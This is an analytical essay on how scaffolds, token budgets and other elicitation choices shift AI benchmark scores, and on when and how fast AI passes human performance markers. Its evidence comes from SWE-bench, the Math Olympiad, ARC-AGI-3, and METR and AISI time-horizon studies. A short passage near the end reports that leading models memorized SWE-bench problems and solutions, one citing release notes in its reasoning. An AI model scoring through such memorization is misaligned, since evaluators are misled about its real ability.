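A model's score on longer programming work can vary widely with its scaffold. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that people have checked. With a simple scaffold that provided two command shells and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens, the model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Top scaffolds usually allow more computation per problem and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again.

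This comparison has two weaknesses as evidence of a later crossing. SWE-bench Verified has no established range of human scores, so it isn't clear whether the model passed any human marker between 33% and 62.2%. And Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, in June and October. If the two scores belong to different versions, some of the difference comes from training.

Mathematics competitions have much better human markers. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, and Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that 67 of the 630 contestants won gold in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before that year's competition. The evaluation project MathArena had the model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the one it rated most promising. It scored 31.6%, too low for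 even a bronze medal. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used the same model to solve five of the six problems correctly, a result they put at about 85.7%. Five complete solutions are worth 35 of the 42 points, enough for gold.

The first prompt in their scaffold instructs the model to be rigorous and to admit when a proof is incomplete. The model then reviews and improves its draft. Given a second prompt, the same model checks the proof line by line and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. It then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious errors persist. The model has no web search, code interpreter or other tools at any stage.

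Part of the improvement comes from a larger token budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and Huang and Yang observed that the first attempt almost always used them all without completing a proof. Each further request gives the model another 32,768. MathArena also allowed many tokens in total, since it sampled 32 solutions per problem, but each solution had to fit into a single request. For proofs that need more tokens than one request allows, continuing an unfinished attempt is more useful than starting many new ones.

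The same scaffold also did well at the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which was held after the scaffold's public release. In MathArena's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human participants. With the scaffold, it scored 94.5% and would have placed third.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* applies a similar interpretation to Google's own 2025 Olympiad result with Deep Think, a more elaborate version of Gemini. No model did well at first on the US Olympiad in March 2025, but the article's author wrote at the time that available models such as OpenAI's o3-mini already had much of what they needed to do well, and that minor improvements would probably be enough. Deep Think later solved one of the problems the author had in mind. Because the prediction came before the result, it is better evidence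 of latent capability than an explanation written afterwards.

In 2026, OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out, and its score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

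GPT-5.6 Sol still didn't reach the average human tester's score, which OpenAI estimated at 48%, but Anthropic's Opus 5 did. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* gives 30.16% as the model's existing score and reports 99.95% with Strands Agents' own scaffold. Developers can study the public games while they write a scaffold, so high scores on those games may overstate how well the same scaffold would do on hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists public-set scores from 5.2% to 100% for other scaffolds between March and July 2026, though differences between the underlying models account for some of that spread.

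### New methods, new weights and new models

A higher score under the same model name may come from a better way of using the same weights, further training by the developer, or a different model. In 2024 METR tried to measure how much the developer's training and outside elicitation each contributed. The test had 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers and questions that required browsing the web. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point extra tokens had stopped raising scores.

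METR first tested GPT-4 as it was after pretraining, using a short prompt with an example of an agent at work and a basic scaffold with two command tools. The model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold, a gain METR reported as 26 percentage points before rounding. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's strongest scaffold.

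METR's staff then improved the scaffold around the June version. They used OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning. They also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to select the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate by 8 points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 6 points on each score.

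The 26 points are an upper limit on what GPT-4 gained after its release, because part of the training between the raw model and the June version took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and more work might have raised its score and narrowed the difference. But METR's 8 points are weak evidence of a ceiling, because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's commercial service and left many known techniques untried.

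METR's small improvement came under different circumstances from the large ones of 2025 and 2026. Gemini at the Olympiad and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 had been running under conditions that cut short or discarded their reasoning, whereas METR's basic scaffold had no such obvious fault. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic one with the same model. The models have also changed. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits.

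AISI also provides a clear case of further training under an unchanged name. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights). AISI runs two simulated attacks on small company networks: a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, and Cooling Tower, which no model had previously completed. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If a table listed both checkpoints as "Mythos Preview", the improvement would seem to come from a better way of using an old model rather than from changed weights.

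Models with similar names can also have different pretraining. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its 2024 comparison because the model probably had different pretraining, so a higher score could not have been clearly attributed to post-training. For crossing estimates, it is safest to treat each checkpoint as a separate model with its own release date. Light fine-tuning by a tester can still count as elicitation if it stays within a stated budget too small to teach the skill. Developers seldom disclose how much training separates two checkpoints, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether an update meets that condition.

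### Three dates for one crossing

Once the model is fixed, a crossing can still carry three different dates:

- *The model's release.* This is the latest date by which a model with the ability existed, whether or not anyone knew.
- *The first demonstration.* This is the day on which someone first got the model past the marker in a test.
- *The publication of the result.* This is when other people could learn of it.

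PaLM's ten crossings on BIG-Bench Hard can be dated as early as April 2022 or as late as October 2022, and the demonstrations happened at some point in between. The April date depends on counting the announcement of PaLM as its release, since Google gave outside developers access only in 2023.

Release dates are well documented, and METR uses them for its time horizons. Pimpale and colleagues also use them, even for scores from the best public scaffolds, so a score is dated to the model's release even if the scaffold came out months later. This suits the question of when latent capability arrived, but the record keeps changing. If someone gets an old model past a marker next year, the crossing date moves back to that model's release, which may be earlier than the release of the model now recorded as first. People have also had less time to find good methods for recent models, which can affect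 the measured speed as well as the dates.

Demonstration dates suit studies of what people could do with AI at a given time. A later discovery about an old model doesn't change them, though an earlier private test may come to light and move the date back. Publication dates are the easiest to find, and they suit studies of what the public or a government could have known. They are the least informative about the technology itself, because a journal can take months to publish a result and a company may never publish it.

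Two scaffolds can give the same model very different scores without any delay between the results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own method of preserving reasoning. ARC Prize published both scores together.

### How far published tests trail the frontier

Many research papers that could show a crossing test models that others have already surpassed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited the literature to measure how far behind these models were. They found 112,303 candidate papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026, of which 18,574 evaluated a named language model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They used an AI model to extract details from the papers and ranked the language models by the Epoch Capabilities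 Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

The best model in the median paper was 10.45 ECI points below the best publicly available model at the time of the test, and this gap grew by 4.07 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, and by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A gap of 10.45 points is therefore about 9 months of progress at the faster rate and about 21 months at the slower rate.

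The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed evaluation dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could examine state when the evaluation took place. For the rest, they assumed it happened 180 days before publication, or at the model's release if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a ranked model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about 3 months at the current rate. These papers may not be typical, since researchers who record their test dates may also take more care to use recent models.

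Publication adds a further delay, during which the frontier keeps moving. In April 2023, the average model in newly published papers was 7.64 points behind that month's frontier. By April 2026, it was 22.46 points behind, nearly three times as far. Measured in time, the lag grew less, from roughly 15 months at the older rate of progress to 19 months at the current one. Most of the widening in points therefore reflects faster progress at the frontier rather than slower researchers.

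Old models also stay in use for a long time. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, though this count includes papers that say only "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5 by default. Some of the gap also comes from papers that test a cheaper version, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available.

The audit measures which models researchers tested, not how well they elicited the models' capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests on newer models, so a failure reported for an old model may also hold for newer ones. The papers also omit much of what a reader would need to judge the elicitation. Among full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% state whether it was on, and among those on models that can use tools, 5.6% state whether the model had access to them.

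These omissions make the three dates hard to recover. A name such as "GPT-4" doesn't identify the checkpoint, so the release date is uncertain. The demonstration date is usually missing; only 5% of coding papers give one, compared with 28% of medical papers. For most published results, only the publication date is certain.

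## Does the choice of basis change the speed of crossing, or only its date?

Better elicitation can bring forward both the date when AI passes the weak human marker and the date when it passes the strong one. If both dates move by the same amount, the crossing starts earlier but takes just as long. The crossing becomes shorter only if elicitation brings the second date forward by more than the first.

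### Shift and slope

If ability under a fixed protocol rises by b units a year and the human range is W units wide, the crossing takes W/b years. Let g be the *elicitation bonus*, the amount by which the best available elicitation beats the fixed protocol on a given date.

If the bonus is constant, AI reaches every level g/b years earlier than under the fixed protocol. Both markers move by the same amount, so the crossing still takes W/b years. If the bonus grows by k units a year, best-available ability rises by b + k units a year, and the crossing takes W/(b + k) years.

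For example, suppose the human range is 10 units wide, and fixed-protocol ability passes the weak marker at year 0 and rises by 4 units a year. The crossing takes 10/4 = 2.5 years. A constant bonus of 2 units makes the crossing begin and end 2/4 of a year (six months) earlier but doesn't change its length. If the bonus is instead 2 units at year 0 and grows by 2.4 units a year, ability rises by 6.4 units a year and the crossing takes about 1.6 years. A bonus that shrinks over time makes the crossing longer.

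| Elicitation bonus | AI passes the weak marker | AI passes the strong marker | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed protocol) | Year 0 | Year 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Constant at 2 units | Year −0.5 | Year 2.0 | 2.5 years |
| 2 units at year 0, growing by 2.4 a year | Year −0.3 | Year 1.25 | 1.6 years |
| 2 units at year 0, shrinking by 0.5 a year | Year −0.6 | Year 2.3 | 2.9 years |

A large bonus can therefore leave the speed unchanged. A constant bonus of 20 units would bring the whole crossing forward by five years, but the crossing would still take 2.5 years. The effect on speed depends on how large k is compared with b.

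The bonus doesn't have to change steadily for this reasoning to work. Let g_w be the bonus when AI passes the weak marker and g_s the bonus when it passes the strong one. Better elicitation covers g_s − g_w units of the human range, and better models have to cover the rest, so

crossing time = (W − (g_s − g_w)) / b

In the third row of the table, the bonus is 1.25 units at the weak marker and 5 at the strong one. Better models have to cover only 6.25 of the 10 units, which takes them about 1.6 years.

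### Why raw percentages mislead

The derivation assumes that a unit of ability means the same thing everywhere in the human range. Test percentages don't meet this assumption because they can't go below 0 or above 100. A scaffold that raises a score of 50% by 20 points can raise a score of 90% by at most 10.

*Log-odds* avoid the problem. If a model succeeds with probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. Suppose an elicitation method always adds 1 to the log-odds. It raises a score of 5% to 13%, 50% to 73%, and 90% to 96%, which are gains of 8, 23 and 6 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the percentages would conclude that the method became more powerful and then lost most of its effect, even though it added the same amount to the log-odds each time.

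For time horizons, the corresponding scale is the logarithm of task length. The two scales are closely related. In the logistic curve that METR fits, the log-odds of success on a task of length t are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (ln h − ln t)

where h is the model's 50% horizon. For a task of fixed length, the log-odds rise in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon, as long as β is the same for each model. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore gives log-odds that rise in a straight line.

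On the log-time scale, a constant bonus multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If horizons double every D months, multiplying them by M is worth

D × log₂(M) months

of progress. With a doubling time of six months, a method that quadruples the horizon is worth a year. On an ordinary time scale, the same method would add 30 minutes to a ten-minute horizon and 12 hours to a four-hour one, and would seem to be improving fast.

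Some evidence suggests that progress is close to linear on these scales. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends in time horizons for models from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. But elicitation bonuses may not be constant in log-odds, and a bonus can grow on one reasonable scale but not on another. The choice of scale doesn't change the observed dates of past crossings, because whether a model passes a marker doesn't depend on the scale. It does affect the explanation of those crossings and any forecast that extends a fitted line.

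### Two ways to get the wrong speed

People have had less time to find good methods for recent models, which introduces error. Suppose every model eventually gets a bonus of 2 units, but researchers find only 1 unit a year for the first two years after release. Suppose also that fixed-protocol ability again rises by 4 units a year, and that a researcher dates each result to the model's release.

If a new model reaches the strong marker today without any bonus, the best-available curve for the last two years rises by only 3 units a year, because each newer model has had less time to gain its bonus. On the researcher's graph, AI passed the weak marker three years ago, so the crossing seems to have taken 3 years. Two years from now, when every model on the graph has its full bonus, the graph will show that a model released six months before today reached the strong marker. The date for the weak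 marker will be unchanged, so the measured crossing time will be 2.5 years, which is the true figure.

This flattening at the latest end is probably smaller in practice than in the example. Researchers seldom keep working on old models, so bonuses often stop growing long before anyone has found the best method. Some kinds of elicitation are also available on a model's first day, such as giving it a large token budget.

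A researcher can also make the crossing look too fast by dating the weak marker with a crude test and the strong marker with an elaborate one. In the running example, the weak marker then gets no bonus and the strong one gets 2 units, so the apparent crossing time is (10 − 2)/4 = 2 years. Using either test for both markers would have given 2.5 years. The mistake is easy to make when the results come from different years, because early models may have been tested with only a plain prompt and later ones with tools, a scaffold and far more tokens.

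The same arithmetic can describe a real acceleration. If nobody had the elaborate method when AI passed the weak marker, people at the time could get only the crude result, and for them the crossing took 2 years. Using that figure is an error only if the researcher wants to know how fast the models improved.

Testers sometimes change the test partway through a series of results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after a major upgrade of the scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI re-tested key models and now starts its default graph at the new version. If it had added the new results to the old ones, the upgrade would have looked like a burst of progress in early 2026.

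The measured speed can also change, as it did when METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 days under the old tasks and infrastructure. Going from half-hour to eight-hour tasks would take about 17 months at the new rate and 22 months at the old one. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from elicitation, because METR changed the tasks and infrastructure together, and the two sets of models overlap but are not identical.

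### What a larger token budget does to the speed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how the speed depends on one part of elicitation, the token budget, while keeping the rest nearly the same. Its suite consists of narrow cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. Human experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated how long the others would take. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

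AISI keeps that budget low so that results stay comparable over time. At that budget, the time horizons of frontier models doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was 8 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's data on software tasks for the same success rate and roughly the same period.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, compares this budget of 2.5 million tokens per task with one of 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. At the current frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

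The increase from 2 to 14 hours is sevenfold, or about 2.8 doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that equals about 13 months of progress. A tester who kept to the smaller budget would have to wait roughly that long for a new model to reach 14 hours. Measuring the weak marker at 2.5 million tokens and the strong marker at 50 million would therefore make the crossing appear about 13 months shorter than it was.

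If every model had gained sevenfold, the larger budget would have changed only the crossing dates. The steeper trend means newer models gained more. A 60% steeper trend corresponds to k = 0.6b, the same proportion as in the example with b = 4 and k = 2.4. Over the period AISI examined, going from one task length to another took about 63% as long (1/1.6) at the larger budget.

Suppose horizons at 2.5 million tokens doubled exactly twice during that year. At 50 million tokens they would have doubled 3.2 times. For the larger budget to make horizons seven times as long at the end of the year, it must have made them about three times as long at the start. On these assumptions, more than half of the final advantage, measured in doublings, existed at the start and changed only the dates of crossing. The rest arose during the year and made progress faster.

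Dividing the 4.7-month doubling time by 1.6 does not give the doubling time at 50 million tokens. The 4.7-month figure comes from a fit to models from late 2024 to February 2026, while the 60% comes from comparing two fits, one for each token budget, to models of the past year. That year includes Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both exceeded the 4.7-month trend by a wide margin. The 60% does not measure how fast either trend was in earlier years.

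The conversion into 13 months also depends on the 4.7-month doubling time. If recent progress at the small budget has been faster, the sevenfold gain is worth fewer months. At the 8-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, it would have been worth about 22 months.

#### Why the bonus grows

The likely reason is that longer tasks use more tokens. AISI looked at the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task in its own set and METR's. This minimum rose with human working time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A low cap barely lowers an old model's score, because most tasks that need more tokens than the cap allows are too hard for it. A newer model could solve some of those tasks with enough tokens, so the cap lowers its score more.

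The budget is only one of the limits, though, because making it 20 times as large raised the horizon only sevenfold. If nothing else limited models, they would have solved tasks at least 20 times as long. Models also become more efficient, which works against the growth of the bonus. Mythos Preview, for example, solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens.

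A fixed protocol can therefore limit the scores of later models more than those of earlier ones. AISI's two budgets each set the same limit for every model, yet they give different speeds. Even 50 million tokens may not be enough, since AISI reports that the latest models scored higher still with 100 million or more. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer models usually gain more from large budgets, though the gains vary widely between benchmarks.

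#### How far to trust the 60%

Only a few models have ever been at the frontier, so each one strongly affects the fitted line. AISI tested this for the 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, the sevenfold gain would equal 11 to 14 months of progress.

Estimates at the top of the scale are less reliable. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for them. The longest task took 12 hours when AISI described the suite in May 2026, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. Some models now succeed on nearly all of the long tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limits of their ability. For this reason, AISI considered horizons without the token cap impossible to calculate in May. Its later analysis uses a penalised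 fit, which prevents extreme estimates, and the highest horizons probably depend on the strength of the penalty.

A second measurement supports the shift but can't confirm the change in slope. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study in which GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget increased from 2 million to 10 million. The study found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this gain equals about 10 months of progress at that rate. Showing a steeper slope would also require measuring how much older models gain from the same increase.

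Both measurements are about cybersecurity, where a model can try an attack, see whether it works and try again. The 60% may not carry over to fields where a model gets little feedback. The direction of the effect is well supported for cybersecurity, since it has a plausible cause and AISI saw it both in individual models and in the trend, but its size is a rough estimate from one suite in one year.

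### A forecast on both bases

AISI's comparison covers existing models. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts on two bases that can now be checked.

They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of frontier models by release date, then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. The ratings are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The S-shaped curve is a straight line in log-odds, so the two steps together make the log-odds of success rise steadily with time, as in the derivation above.

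To choose a method, they tested six candidates on past data from 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. For frontier models, the method based on Elo had a root-mean-square error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from release dates. A method that replaced Elo with a statistical summary of benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for more of the leading models. Some of the predictions were only two months ahead, so these tests are little evidence of how accurate the method is over a year or more.

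Pimpale and colleagues based their low-elicitation forecast on 17 models, all in the same simple scaffold. Their high-elicitation forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards, where almost every data point came from a different scaffold. For January 2026, they predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. They expected the best systems to reach 90% around March 2026 (95% confidence interval October 2025 to September 2027) and models in a simple scaffold to reach it in January 2028.

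The gap between the two forecasts partly reflects how much work people had put into a benchmark. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the predictions for January 2026 were much closer, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that far less effort had gone into Cybench. A bonus can therefore be small because few people have looked for a better method, or grow because a benchmark has become popular.

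Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same work, adds that some of the researchers thought the estimates were too conservative. Nearly all the data came from models without reasoning training, and the method did not account for models that learn to use more computation while they work.

#### What happened

For the low-elicitation forecast, the best comparison is mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives every model only a command line. The maintainers of SWE-bench use it to compare models and deliberately don't tune it for higher scores. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an AI benchmarking company's leaderboard, lists 76.4% in this scaffold for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. The forecast of 54% was 22 points too low, more than twice the typical error in the backtests.

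Models in the simple scaffold also passed 90% far earlier than predicted. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 93.4%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British institute and its American counterpart, gives the model's release date as 16 July 2026, about 18 months before January 2028. Another model on the list may have passed 90% even earlier.

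The best systems stayed much closer to the forecast. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the highest score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% on 24 November 2025, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, so the forecast of 87% for January was 6 points too high. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to score above 90%, with 93.9% in Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a list for April 2026. That is about one month after the predicted date, although the model was not yet generally available.

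| | Forecast from February 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 76.4% |
| Best systems, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Simple scaffold passes 90% | January 2028 | July 2026 at the latest |
| Best systems pass 90% | Around March 2026 | April 2026 |

The scaffolds behind the two low-elicitation figures differ. Pimpale and colleagues gave models a command line, a file editor and a Python shell, but stopped them after 50 messages. Vals AI set the token limit as high as each model allowed. Opus 4.5 used about 1 million tokens per task on average, within the original limit of 2 million, but the message limit might have cut off some of its longer attempts. This could explain part of the 22 points but is unlikely to explain most of them, because even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released by July 2025, scored 54.4%.

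#### Two errors that cancelled out

Judging by the log-odds, the high-elicitation forecast looks good partly because of luck. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, an elicitation bonus of about 1.2 in log-odds. The two forecasts for January 2026 imply a bonus of about 1.7, so they assume that elicitation would become more powerful. That assumption is easy to overlook in percentage points, because the gap grows only from 29 to 33.

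The best system's bonus over the simple scaffold shrank to less than 0.3 in log-odds, with scores of 80.9% and 76.4%. Pimpale and colleagues underestimated the models in a simple scaffold by about 1.0 in log-odds and overestimated the bonus by about 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so their forecast for the best systems is only about 0.5 too high.

Reasoning training is a likely cause of both errors. A 2024 model needed a scaffold to make it plan, test its code and try again. Newer models do much of this by themselves, so they score higher in a simple scaffold and gain less from an elaborate one.

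Progress looks faster with the simple scaffold than in the best-available record. The best systems went from 62.2% to 80.9%, neither of which is a human level, in about 13 months, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In Vals AI's simple-scaffold list, the first model above 62.2% with a known date is GPT-5, which scored 69.0% in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80.9% about eight months later, scoring 82.0% in April 2026. The list is missing several models from the first half of 2025, so the true gap may be closer to a year. AISI found the opposite with token budgets, where stronger elicitation made progress faster.

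#### How much the scores mean

The scores are a poor guide to how fast models learned to repair software, even though they determine how the forecasts resolve. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026, saying that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development. It had examined 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the description, and others checked for features that weren't part of the described task.

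That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of them, it could score at most about 84%. This ceiling may be why the best score stalled at 80.9%, and it would narrow the gap between the scores of the simple scaffold and the best systems.

Later models went well beyond 84%, with Vals AI listing 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 as of September 2026. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores have so little room left to rise. Some of those points probably come from memorization. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to the release notes of the software it was repairing. So the forecast that the best systems would pass 90% around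 March 2026 was nearly right about the score, but it is much less clear when models reached the skill that 90% was meant to represent.

#### Is the scaffold bonus shrinking elsewhere?

The gap between scaffolds doesn't seem to be wide on METR's tasks, which suggests that faulty problems aren't the only reason it narrowed. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds simply lets the model act, see the result and act again. Neither product gave its model, Opus 4.5 or GPT-5, a longer time horizon than METR's scaffolds did.

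On SWE-bench Verified itself, such products now do worse than the minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. But the attempts in the products cost half as much or less, so they may have ended sooner. Their scores are not a fair measure of what the best possible scaffold could add.

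Results are more mixed on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems that OpenAI recommends as a replacement. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared Codex with a scaffold that has only a command line. The advantage of Codex was 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. It was still large for the smaller versions of GPT-5.4, with scores rising from 38.3% to 50.7% for mini and from 37.4% to 52.1% for nano. This fits the idea that strong models need less help from a scaffold, though OpenAI may also have trained the small versions to rely on the tools in Codex. Because the scaffold bonus can differ between models released at the same time, a trend used to estimate crossing speed could show a change in the bonus that comes only from its mix of large and small models.

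## Should the human side be elicited too?

A human marker is a measured performance too, although so far we have treated only the AI's score as variable. A programmer's score depends on the deadline, the tools, the instructions and the pay for a good result. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that testers can underestimate people, just as they can underestimate models, by putting too little effort into elicitation.

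Better conditions for the AI alone bring a crossing forward, and better conditions for people alone delay it. If AI ability rises by b units a year, conditions that add u units to a human marker delay the date when AI passes it by u/b years. The crossing time changes only if the two markers rise by different amounts. Call these amounts u_w for the weak marker and u_s for the strong one, and let g_w and g_s be the AI's elicitation bonuses at the two markers, as before. Then

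crossing time = (W + (u_s − u_w) − (g_s − g_w)) / b

In the earlier example, with a range of 10 units, progress of 4 units a year and a constant bonus, the crossing took 2.5 years. If a longer deadline adds 1 unit to a beginner's score and 3 to an expert's, the range widens to 12 units and the crossing takes 3 years.

Long training is part of the marker, since it separates ImageNet's trained annotator from the amateurs. Ten minutes of instructions and practice are elicitation, because they help people show a skill they already have. The line between training and elicitation is as blurred for people as it is for fine-tuned models.

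### Preparing one side for the test

An early dispute about grammar shows how much a little preparation can matter. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Lakretz and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models on subject–verb agreement in nested clauses. In "The keys that the man near the shelves holds are old", for example, "are" has to agree with "keys", although "man" and "shelves" are closer. People did better, but they had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models saw the sentences without explanation or examples.

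Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the prompt to match the preparation people had received. Language models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those in the human test. These results are too old to be evidence about current models, but they undermine the original conclusion that people were ahead.

Lampinen could also have made the conditions equal by testing people without preparation. That would probably have lowered the human scores instead of raising the models', and the two corrections could lead to different conclusions about who is ahead. A researcher who wants to know whether models can handle nested grammar at all should prepare both the people and the models.

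Some comparisons use no measured human score. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. A critic may expect near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's errors as slips. If real people score 85% under the same conditions, setting the human level at 100% makes a model appear to reach that level later than it does.

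### How long people get

For open-ended work, where a solution can always be improved, the time limit is part of the marker. In RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven machine learning research tasks, human experts had eight hours to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues then set the pass mark for models at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours. OpenAI's o3 reached it in 40% of attempts, and none of the models from before 2025 reached it in more than 11%. A two-hour or thirty-hour limit would have given a different pass mark and possibly a different verdict on o3.

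At the 2025 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, whether AI had passed the best humans depended on when the scores were compared. The finals include a heuristic contest, in which programmers look for the best solution they can find to a problem too hard to solve exactly. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it. AI had passed the best human finalists by the scores after three hours, but not by the scores after ten.

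In 2026 OpenAI's system won the heuristic contest easily. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

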